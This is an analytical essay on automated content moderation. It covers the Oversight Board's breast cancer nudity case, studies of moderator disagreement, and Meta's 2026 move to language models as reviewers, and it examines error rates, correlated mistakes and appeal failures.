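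The jurors' ratings are only predictions, and fairly rough ones. On a five-point scale, the model missed an individual juror's rating by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier. Someone must also choose the jury, and a platform could pick one that gives the answers it prefers. But a conventional classifier also has a jury, made up of whoever happens to label the data, and usually nobody notices that this is a choice.

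### Disputed cases on Reddit

Records of real moderators overruling one another avoid some of the problems of toxicity surveys. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

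Alipour and colleagues report that one in seven cases was disputed, but they counted actions, not cases. Disputed cases accounted for 578,000 of the 4.3 million actions, and each must have involved at least two actions. So at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million cases were disputed, or one in thirteen. Moderators may not have agreed about the rest, since often only one of them may have acted. The communities studied had also chosen to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial, so they don't represent Reddit as a whole.

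Many disputes were corrections of crude software. One filter removed a comment with the word "entrenched" because it contains "tren", which the filter blocked as part of a ban on transgender topics. Another removed a European's joke about being a "europoor" because the word was on a racism list. People judged such cases easily, and a better model should too. It is unclear how many disputes began this way, because the study puts the share that involved a bot at 46% in one place and implies at least 87% in another.

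Alipour and colleagues tested how well six language models could predict the final decision in 24,000 cases, giving them the comment and the community's description and rules. They averaged each model's performance on removals and approvals, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.59 on cases where a person had overruled a bot, but only about 0.51 where people had overruled each other.

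Even on undisputed human decisions, Llama 70B scored only 0.61. Missing context probably explains much of the low score. Nearly 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had acted on a whole conversation, so the reason for a removal was often not in the comment itself, and the models did not see the rest of the conversation. A platform that blamed the low scores on weak models might buy a better model when it should have given its existing one more information.

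A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether people will disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested this on 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset that preserves each annotator's rating. The correlation between a language model's stated confidence and human disagreement was 0.26, so confidence accounted for only about 7% of the variation in disagreement. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators will therefore decide many contested ones automatically.

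Wawer and Chudziak got a better signal by prompting five copies of the same small model to judge each item from different standpoints, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They then compared the verdicts and the written reasons. When the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, the item might involve a real conflict of values. The full method raised the correlation with human disagreement to 0.41, though measuring only how much the reasons differed gave 0.38. Both signals leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

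### Sorting by category

In 2020 Facebook and YouTube gave special treatment to the categories where they thought a missed violation would do the most harm. Ranking categories by harm is sensible, but it does not show which posts software can judge reliably.

YouTube's child safety category included both abuse images and dares posted without bad intent. A system can identify a copy of a known abuse image by matching alone, but judging a dare requires estimating whether a child might get hurt copying it. The extremism category included both propaganda and evidence of war crimes, such as the Syrian footage that disappeared from YouTube, and the nudity category included both pornography and health information.

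An average error rate for such a category can be misleading. Suppose that software flags 1,000 items for child safety, and misjudges 1% of the 900 copies of known abuse images and 40% of the 100 videos of dares. Its error rate for the category is 4.9%, but 40 of its 49 mistakes concern dares. If the platform automates the whole category, people who film harmless dares suffer most of the errors. If it sends everything to reviewers, they spend nine tenths of their time on distressing images that software could have handled.

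A case's category still gives some indication of whether people will disagree about it. On Reddit, link and formatting violations were rarely disputed, and spam caused relatively few disputes, while trolling made up nearly 10% of disputed cases and only 5% of undisputed ones. Trolling is harder to judge than a breach of a comment length limit because it depends on what the writer intended. But disputes over general content rules were uncommon in most communities and frequent in one devoted to gaming, where the keyword filters seem to have worked badly. Classifying those rules as either routine or difficult across the whole platform would therefore have been wrong for some communities.

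It would be better to sort cases by the task the software has to perform. Finding copies of an image that people have confirmed as abuse and identifying dangerous dares are different tasks, even if both come under child safety, and a platform can measure the error rate of each. Sorting this way also makes it easier to see when software is performing the wrong task, as it did on Instagram in October 2020.

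### The breast cancer post

That month a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram as part of Pink October, an international campaign to raise awareness of breast cancer. A title in Portuguese explained its purpose. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of them showed uncovered female nipples.

A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post without human review. The rules Facebook applied to Instagram generally prohibited uncovered female nipples but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. The software had failed to detect the words "breast cancer" in the top left of the picture. The user appealed to Facebook, but people did not review every appeal, and there is no public evidence that a person reviewed this one.

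The user then turned to the Oversight Board, which announced on 1 December 2020 that it would take the case. Facebook restored the post and admitted its mistake, which it had discovered only because of the Board. It then asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that the two sides no longer disagreed. The Board refused, holding that the disagreement needed to exist only at the time the user exhausted Facebook's own process. Otherwise, Facebook could have avoided a ruling by correcting its mistake once the Board had pointed it out.

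Facebook also argued that it didn't matter whether software or a person had removed the post, and that the Oversight Board should look only at the outcome. The Board rejected that argument too in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, its decision of 28 January 2021. It overturned the removal and criticised the use of automation without adequate human oversight. Because the rule treated women's nipples differently from men's, errors in enforcing it were likely to affect mainly women. The Board also noted that restoring the post in December could not make up for its absence during the October campaign.

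The Oversight Board found that the post fell "squarely" within the exception, and Facebook agreed. The words that decided the case were in the picture itself. The classifier may have been quite confident, in which case sorting by confidence would not have sent the post to a reviewer. It had been trained to detect nudity, and the picture contained nudity. The mistake was to treat a visible nipple as proof that the post broke the rule.

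The Board recommended better recognition of text in images, notices telling users when software had acted against them, and human review of appeals against automated nudity removals. It wanted Facebook to continuously recheck a representative sample of automated removals, and to publish how many it made under each rule and what share people later reversed. It also recommended enforcing the rules against child abuse and non-consensual images directly, instead of relying on an overly broad nudity rule to catch them. The Board still accepted that software may need to remove such images quickly.

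Facebook responded on 25 February 2021, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. In July it introduced software on Instagram that was better at finding references to breast cancer in text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, this software sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 items that Instagram would previously have removed.

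That is about 80 posts a day for one exception to one rule. Meta's figure doesn't include how many of them reviewers then allowed, so we can't tell how many mistakes were prevented. But it shows that a platform can identify some difficult cases in advance once it knows which exception to look for. Facebook started looking for this one after a user took a complaint to the Oversight Board.

### Rules or judgment

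On one view, clear rules make most moderation decisions mechanical, and software applies such rules more consistently than people do. Huang quotes Meta's claim that "in most cases, identification is a simple matter". Meta has an interest in saying so and gave no figure, but the Reddit logs are compatible with the claim, since at most one case in thirteen drew opposing actions.

A legal experiment by Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, offers better evidence that software can be more consistent. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that earlier researchers had given to 61 American federal judges. A woman had been seriously injured in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas would cap part of her compensation at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. In some versions, the judge had to follow a fixed rule and apply the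 law of the place where the accident happened. In others, the judge had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs (25 for each of eight versions of the case), while the judges gave it 52% of the time. This is a good reason to expect software to apply a moderation rule more evenly than a large group of reviewers would, if the rule has a definite answer and the software has all the facts. Platforms can also make their rules more definite. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports initial success in making models more consistent by rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models how to interpret them.

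But many of the judges seem to have departed from the law because they thought the cap unfair to a badly injured woman. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the fixed rule and 17 under the looser standard. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a standard gives judges discretion, so some of these "errors" may have been legitimate decisions. In their earlier *Judge AI* (2026), they similarly found that GPT followed legal rules and disregarded other considerations, and they discuss the view that bending a rule can be a normal part of applying the law.

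The experiment also removed much of what makes moderation difficult. Every judge, human or AI, received written findings of fact, arguments from both sides and the relevant legal texts, whereas a moderator deciding about "Cheesehead" usually gets only the post.

The opposing view is that applying a rule always takes judgment, because no rule can anticipate every case. A standard example is whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to an ambulance. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that language models can hide such questions by giving one answer where a term has several reasonable meanings. It gives the example of an American judge who asked a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". A more capable model would not solve this problem, because the mistake is assuming there is only one correct answer.

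Facebook once removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it because of its historical importance. Its rule against child nudity was clear, but it conflicted with the value of showing people what war does. In another case that Huang describes, Facebook removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board found that the removal followed Facebook's rules, so a classifier that removed the comment would have been scored as accurate. But the Board overturned the removal because it violated the company's stated values and human rights standards.

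Software may fail to recognise when an exception applies, even if the rule states it clearly. Many platforms prohibit certain statements but allow people to quote them in criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* reports that language models failed to distinguish such criticism from the original statement in at least 15–20% of cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step substantially reduced these mistakes, so the difficulty is at least partly due to the models and may shrink as they improve.

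The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because writing a clearer rule means making more of the judgments in advance. A ban on all uncovered nipples would be easy to automate, but its author would have decided in advance to remove breast cancer campaigns. An exception for health information would protect the campaigns, but a person or software would then have to decide what qualifies. Almost all the judgment can happen in advance for copies of confirmed images or limits on length. Much of the judgment about trolling, reclaimed slurs and footage of violence has to wait for the individual post, because it depends on intentions and circumstances that the rule's author never saw.

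Automated decisions also vary from one system to another. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems classified identical sentences very differently, especially when the sentences concerned certain demographic groups. A platform that replaces one model with another may therefore change which insults it removes and whom it protects, even if its rules stay the same.

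## Large language models in the reviewer's place

In 2020 Facebook had to run its classifiers without most of the people who normally checked them. In 2026 its owner, Meta, gave much of the checking to large language models. By June 2026 these models had taken over about half the work of deciding cases that classifiers and users flag for review.

### How a language model reviews a post

A classifier of the kind used in 2020 learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled, without processing the written policy, and outputs only a score. A language model can work from the policy itself. The platform supplies the policy, with its definitions and exceptions, along with the post and any context it chooses to include, such as the conversation above a comment. The model returns a verdict, usually with the clause that the post breaks and a short explanation. Software then carries out the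 verdict, or passes the post to a person if the model's confidence is too low.

A classifier trained to find threats may give a high score to the comment "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends" because the words resemble those of real threats. A language model that also receives the surrounding conversation about a television series can recognise the comment as a joke. If the platform leaves the conversation out, the model has to guess, as a human reviewer would.

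Rules are also easier to change with a language model. A platform could exempt volunteers who sewed masks for hospitals by adding a sentence to its policy, and the model could apply it to the next post. With a classifier, people would first have to label examples of volunteers' posts. Being able to change rules faster would have helped considerably in March 2020, though a platform would still have to check that the model applied the new sentence correctly.

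A model's explanation of its verdict can help a second reviewer see where the model misread a post. But a model can write a sensible explanation for a wrong verdict, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached that verdict.

Meta also trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Appeals give decisions a second review, but users choose what to appeal, so the cases are not typical. The models may also have learned the reviewers' habitual mistakes. As models take over more of the work, people make fewer new decisions that later models can be trained on, which is the problem Zuckerberg described in March 2020.

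### From first tests to half of the review requests

In May 2025 Meta reported that it had begun testing language models trained on its Community Standards, and that they were starting to outperform people in some policy areas. It was already using them to take posts out of review queues when they were highly confident that a post broke no rule. This gave reviewers more time for likely violations, but it also meant that the models' first mistakes on live posts would mostly be violations left up, which don't show up in Meta's precision figures or in appeals against removals.

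In December 2025 Meta said that, in a test, the newest models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than either its existing software or its reviewers did. It planned to move to such models "over the next few years".

Meta (2026) announced the change in March. It said it would deploy the new systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods" and would rely less on outside contractors. These have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta considered the technology well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions. According to Meta's companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), these include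 the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

Three months later the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta aimed to reach 90% or more in some categories by the end of 2026. A review request is a case that would otherwise have gone to a person, so the figure excludes cases that older software already decided on its own. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by the digital rights network APC, describes a plan to replace 90% of Meta's content moderation, but the reported goal covered only certain types of content.

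The models were handling half of all review requests by June, which is fast for a transition that Meta said in March would take several years. Some of that share may date from 2025, when the models were already clearing posts from queues. Still, insiders told the Financial Times that the rollout was too quick and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta disputes. They also said the main motive was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies that too, and says the purpose is better enforcement.

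Meta also told staff to switch its moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Moderation models often disagree about the same sentence, so a good test result for Gemini may not hold for Muse Spark.

### What Meta's tests can establish

Meta's main claim is that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If reviewers found 1,000 violations in a queue and wrongly removed 100 permitted posts, the models would find 1,100 and wrongly remove 87. Precision would rise from 91% to 93%. If the figures are right, the models are better on average at distinguishing violations from permitted posts, since moving a threshold can't reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals.

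The improvement is modest, though, since 87 of every 100 mistakes remain, and Meta's published precision on Facebook has barely changed since the autumn of 2025.

The results for adult sexual solicitation are much better. According to Meta, its AI caught twice as much violating content as its review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower. Suppose that reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Twice the number of correct removals would be 1,800. If "rate of mistakes" means the share of removals that are wrong, it would fall from 10% to 4%, so the AI would make 75 mistakes in 1,875 removals. The number of wrongful removals would fall by a quarter rather than by 60%, but this would still be an excellent result because Meta would also catch twice as many violations.

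It is unclear whether the reviewers and the AI judged the same posts. If they did, the reviewers missed at least half of the violations, which would be a startling failure rate for trained staff. If the AI scanned many more posts than the reviewers had time for, the doubling reflects capacity as well as judgment. Either result would be useful to a platform, but only a comparison on the same posts would support the claim that a model is better at deciding a case.

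Several of Meta's other results concern finding offenders and don't compare decisions. The company says one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It also says that better detection of impersonation helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. These may be valuable improvements, particularly against scams, but we can learn little from them about how well a model would judge a reclaimed slur or a video from a war.

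Meta has not published the number of posts in its tests, the error rates behind the percentages, or results by language and type of violation. Without the error rates, 13% fewer mistakes could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 30% to 26%. Meta also hasn't explained who decided which verdicts were correct. It compares the models with its "most experienced reviewers", who may also have supplied the correct answers. If they did, a mistake is a disagreement with an experienced reviewer, and a model trained on such reviewers' decisions has an advantage over a new contractor.

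The size of the tests matters because Meta promised to switch only when a model had done better "in all of our tests", and a model that does better on average can still do worse in some categories or languages. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and the model 8.7%, each would have to judge a separate sample of about 3,900 posts for the difference to exceed the margin of error. Fewer would be enough if both judged the same posts. A company of Meta's size could easily test that many posts. But to establish the same difference for every combination of 20 categories and 80 languages, each side would have to judge about six million posts.

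Meta also kept reporting the same figures while it was changing models and expanding their use. It gave the 13% and 10% to the Financial Times in June, repeated them to the New York Times in July, and in November attributed them to "the latest tests" in its reply to the Guardian. New tests may have produced identical results, but given the changes to the system, we might expect at least one of the figures to change.

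### The reported failures

Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse account in November 2026. According to Harrison Dupré, they said the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rule. One called the result "really a mess" and described trying to contact teams about a problem and finding that they no longer existed. Reports differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had half or two thirds of their former staff left, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that cuts had reduced some groups by half or two thirds.

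These employees are well placed to know what goes wrong, but not necessarily how often. Staff who handle complaints and escalated cases would mostly see failures even if the models had become more accurate overall. Their evidence is strongest on how hard it has become to get a mistake corrected, which Meta's averages don't measure. One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can help.

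Outside counts provide some evidence, but it is weak. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. Part of the rise may be because more people knew where to report takedowns, and the count doesn't show which system was responsible.

The best-known individual cases are wrongful account bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several that the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, learned in March that Meta had flagged accounts with nearly a million followers for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she could not request another review. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia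 Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the Times intervened.

Meta said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, the bans are a reason to replace those tools, although some coverage presents these cases as strong evidence against language models as reviewers. The refused appeals are harder to excuse, since a good appeal system should catch a mistake whichever tool made it.

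The autumn election cases have a similar problem. In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts and favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Wallace, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo found internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to provide equal treatment or face a fine of about $98,000 a day. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring anyone. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too.

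Prosecutors argued that Meta's explanation was less credible because the errors varied by candidate. That variation does call for a fuller explanation, but technical errors can easily affect one side more than the other. Meta's automatic translation, for example, translated "future prisoner" (*presidiário*) as "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. Such an error benefits whichever candidate is called a future prisoner more often, even if nobody intended it to.

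In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on 17 October, at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, another company's AI model, reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a language model judging whether a post broke the rules. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation quoted by Wallace, called relying mainly on such systems during an election "an untested proposition".

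| Failure | System responsible, according to Meta or its staff |
|---|---|
| Number of false positives briefly more than doubled, late 2025 | A bug in a system Meta did not name |
| Five account bans reported in July 2026 | Older moderation tools |
| Restrictions on Lula's campaign, October 2026 | Unspecified technical errors |
| Suspension of No Kings, October 2026 | Network security systems |
| Removal of permitted posts, described by staff in June and November 2026 | The new AI systems |

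Only the last row clearly concerns the new AI systems. The late-2025 bug could easily be blamed on language models because it occurred while Meta was testing them and had begun using them in its queues, but nothing in Meta's report connects the two. An ordinary software fault can apply correct decisions to the wrong posts, or remove posts that no model has judged.

In another incident, in May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. The chatbot used a language model, but it was not reviewing posts. This was a security failure in a system that could act on people's accounts, and better content decisions would not have prevented it.

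Meta is almost the only source of information on which system failed in each case, and it has an interest in protecting the new system's reputation. It could give an independent auditor logs showing which system and version made each decision and whether a person confirmed it. Until it does, the wrongful bans and election cases are good evidence that Meta's automation as a whole makes serious mistakes, but they are of little use for judging how accurate language models are.

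### When thousands of mistakes are the same mistake

Human reviewers misunderstand posts for different reasons. One doesn't know a slang word, another is tired, and a third takes a joke literally. A language model applied to a million posts may misread the same phrase every time. Its errors are correlated, so a mistake on one post makes mistakes on similar posts more likely, and average accuracy does not measure this correlation.

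Suppose Meta's systems flag 100,000 posts that break no rule, 90,000 in English and 10,000 in Swahili. Human reviewers wrongly remove 10% in each language. A language model does better in English and on most Swahili posts, but it mistakes a harmless Swahili protest slogan for a threat.

| Wrongful removals | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 English posts | 9,000 | 6,300 |
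| 2,000 Swahili posts with the slogan | 200 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 other Swahili posts | 800 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, the same improvement that Meta reports, but the share of Swahili posts wrongly removed rises from 10% to 24%. Human reviewers leave up nine out of ten posts with the slogan, so people still see it and can join the protest, whereas the slogan disappears from the platform when the model does the reviewing.

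Appeals make the difference larger, because they correct mistakes only to the extent that the second reviewer makes different ones from the first. If everyone who lost a post with the slogan appeals to a second human reviewer, who also errs 10% of the time, independently of the first, 20 of the human reviewers' 200 wrongful removals remain. If the same model decides the appeals under the same instructions, all 2,000 of its wrongful removals are likely to remain. If human reviewers decide those appeals instead, 200 remain.

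Human reviewers are not fully independent either, since they share guidelines and often trainers. The classifiers of 2020 also made correlated errors, but in normal times a person checked many of their decisions. If one model flags posts, similar models review them and decide appeals, and another labels the samples Meta uses to measure errors, then an error they all make, such as misreading a phrase, can get past every check. Switching them all to Muse Spark makes this more likely than using models from different developers would.

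Correlated errors are at least easier to fix once somebody finds them. Meta could correct the model's mistake about the slogan by adding one sentence to its instructions, then restore all 2,000 posts at once. Correcting 200 scattered human mistakes means finding each one. In a random sample of 400 of the model's 8,700 wrongful removals, about 92 would contain the slogan, and anyone who understood it would quickly see the pattern. On a real platform, such a slogan could be as rare among removals as the Colombian police cartoon, in which case a random sample would probably miss it.

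Checking the model's decisions also requires someone who reads the language. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, and that it can add capacity in any language as needed. That could be a great improvement for people whose language has two reviewers or none, since even a mediocre model may be better than having nobody read their reports. But coverage only means that the model can process a language, and it is harder to find out how well the model works in a language when the platform has few reviewers who read it.

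Meta's main precision figure can't settle this because, according to Meta, it combines samples of posts in multiple languages into one global estimate for each platform. In the example above, that estimate would improve even as results in Swahili got much worse. APC is particularly worried about South Asia, where it argues that online abuse can lead to offline persecution, which makes cuts to Meta's integrity teams a matter of public safety. APC gives no error rates for the new models, but the employees' complaints about languages other than English are a reason to take its concern seriously. Meta could test this concern directly by publishing the 13% comparison for Urdu, Bangla or Swahili alone.

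Mistakes that leave harmful posts up can be correlated too, and they are harder to notice because no one's post is removed. Harrison Dupré writes that Futurism, the site where she works, found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta failed to remove even after users reported them. It isn't public whether software or people rejected those reports. If a single model rejected them, it would probably have rejected further reports of the same kind of video.

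### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok has automated most of its removals. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives the platform's worldwide totals for July to September 2025. The table compares them with the recent YouTube quarter from the earlier discussion of appeals.

| | TikTok, Jul–Sep 2025 | YouTube, recent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 204,534,932 | 9,456,987 |
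| Videos reinstated | 8,950,735 | 72,301 |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 4.4% | 0.8% |

Software both detected and removed 186.6 million of the TikTok videos, or 91%. YouTube's worldwide figures don't provide a comparable percentage because they record whether software or a person first flagged a video, not which of them decided to remove it. TikTok's total removals were about four times its quarterly average in the first half of 2020, when it first relied more on automatic removal. The app has many more users now, and the removed videos were only about 0.7% of uploads.

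TikTok reinstated 4.4% of its removals, more than five times YouTube's share. The difference may have more to do with how many removals get a second look than with the quality of each platform's software. Creators appealed only 5.1% of YouTube's removals, and YouTube granted 15% of those appeals. It would have had to grant 86% to match TikTok's rate. TikTok may make it easier to appeal, recheck more videos on its own initiative, or make more mistakes, but the totals aren't detailed enough to tell which.

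The totals also combine very different kinds of software. They count a removal as automatic whether matching software found a copy of a known video or a language model flagged a borderline joke. A platform could replace all its classifiers with language models without changing the 91%, although users might notice that it was removing very different videos.

### How 2026 differs from 2020

| | 2020 | 2026 |
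|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | The pandemic closed offices within days | Meta chose it after a year of tests |
| What did the reviewers' work | Existing classifiers and matching, or nothing | Language models, for about half of requests by June |
| Decisions reserved for people | Suicide, child exploitation, terrorism | Appeals against disabled accounts, reports to police, other complex decisions |
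| Appeals | None on Instagram, very few on Facebook | Available, but some users report reaching only software |
| The reviewers | Out of the office, most able to work again by mid-May | Contracts ending, jobs cut |

The 2026 models started under much better conditions than the software of 2020. Meta could compare them with working reviewers, introduce them one category at a time, and stop if the results were bad. In March 2020, nobody had tested the classifiers as a substitute for reviewers. A large part of the damage then came from posts that software flagged but nobody reviewed, a gap that language models can reduce because they can at least produce a decision on every post in the queue.

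Meta has also changed which cases it reserves for people. In 2020, it chose them by type of content. The decisions it listed for people in March 2026 mostly come at the end of the process, after software has disabled an account or identified a possible crime. Graphic content, which was very hard to moderate from home in 2020, is now among the work Meta most wants to give to AI. Whatever the effect on accuracy, this benefits moderators because fewer of them have to spend their days looking at killings and abuse.

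A promise that people will make the final decision only helps users whose cases reach a person. Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on coverage by The Canadian Press and CBC News, reports that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal, barred her from appealing again, and left her with only AI chatbots to contact. She never learned which rule her Facebook account had supposedly broken. A person may have decided her appeal in those few minutes, as Meta's policy requires, but she had no way of knowing. Meta did not answer The Canadian Press's questions directly and pointed to a blog post about its support services, including its AI assistant.

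More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. In June 2026, the Oversight Board said that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research into how platforms should use language models, though Meta had already assigned half of its review requests to such models by then.

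In Brazil, Meta went further than its March list. It promised the electoral court, as one of 17 measures, that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. Meta can evidently provide fast human review when a court is threatening it with daily fines. It chose these cases by the harm a mistake could do rather than by a model's confidence. Hanson's business and Ault's 20 years of photographs and contacts got no comparable protection.

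The old system would also be much harder to bring back now than it was in 2020, when Facebook's contractors still had their contracts and knew the rules. In 2026 Meta is letting contracts with outside firms expire. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta also cut about 8,000 of its own jobs in the spring and moved another 7,000 employees. Most of them were probably not moderators, but according to APC the cuts included integrity teams. Meta says it will strengthen its in-house team of specialists. If it later found that its models were failing in a particular language, it would have to recruit reviewers, teach them the rules and set up their psychological support again, while the same models kept deciding cases.
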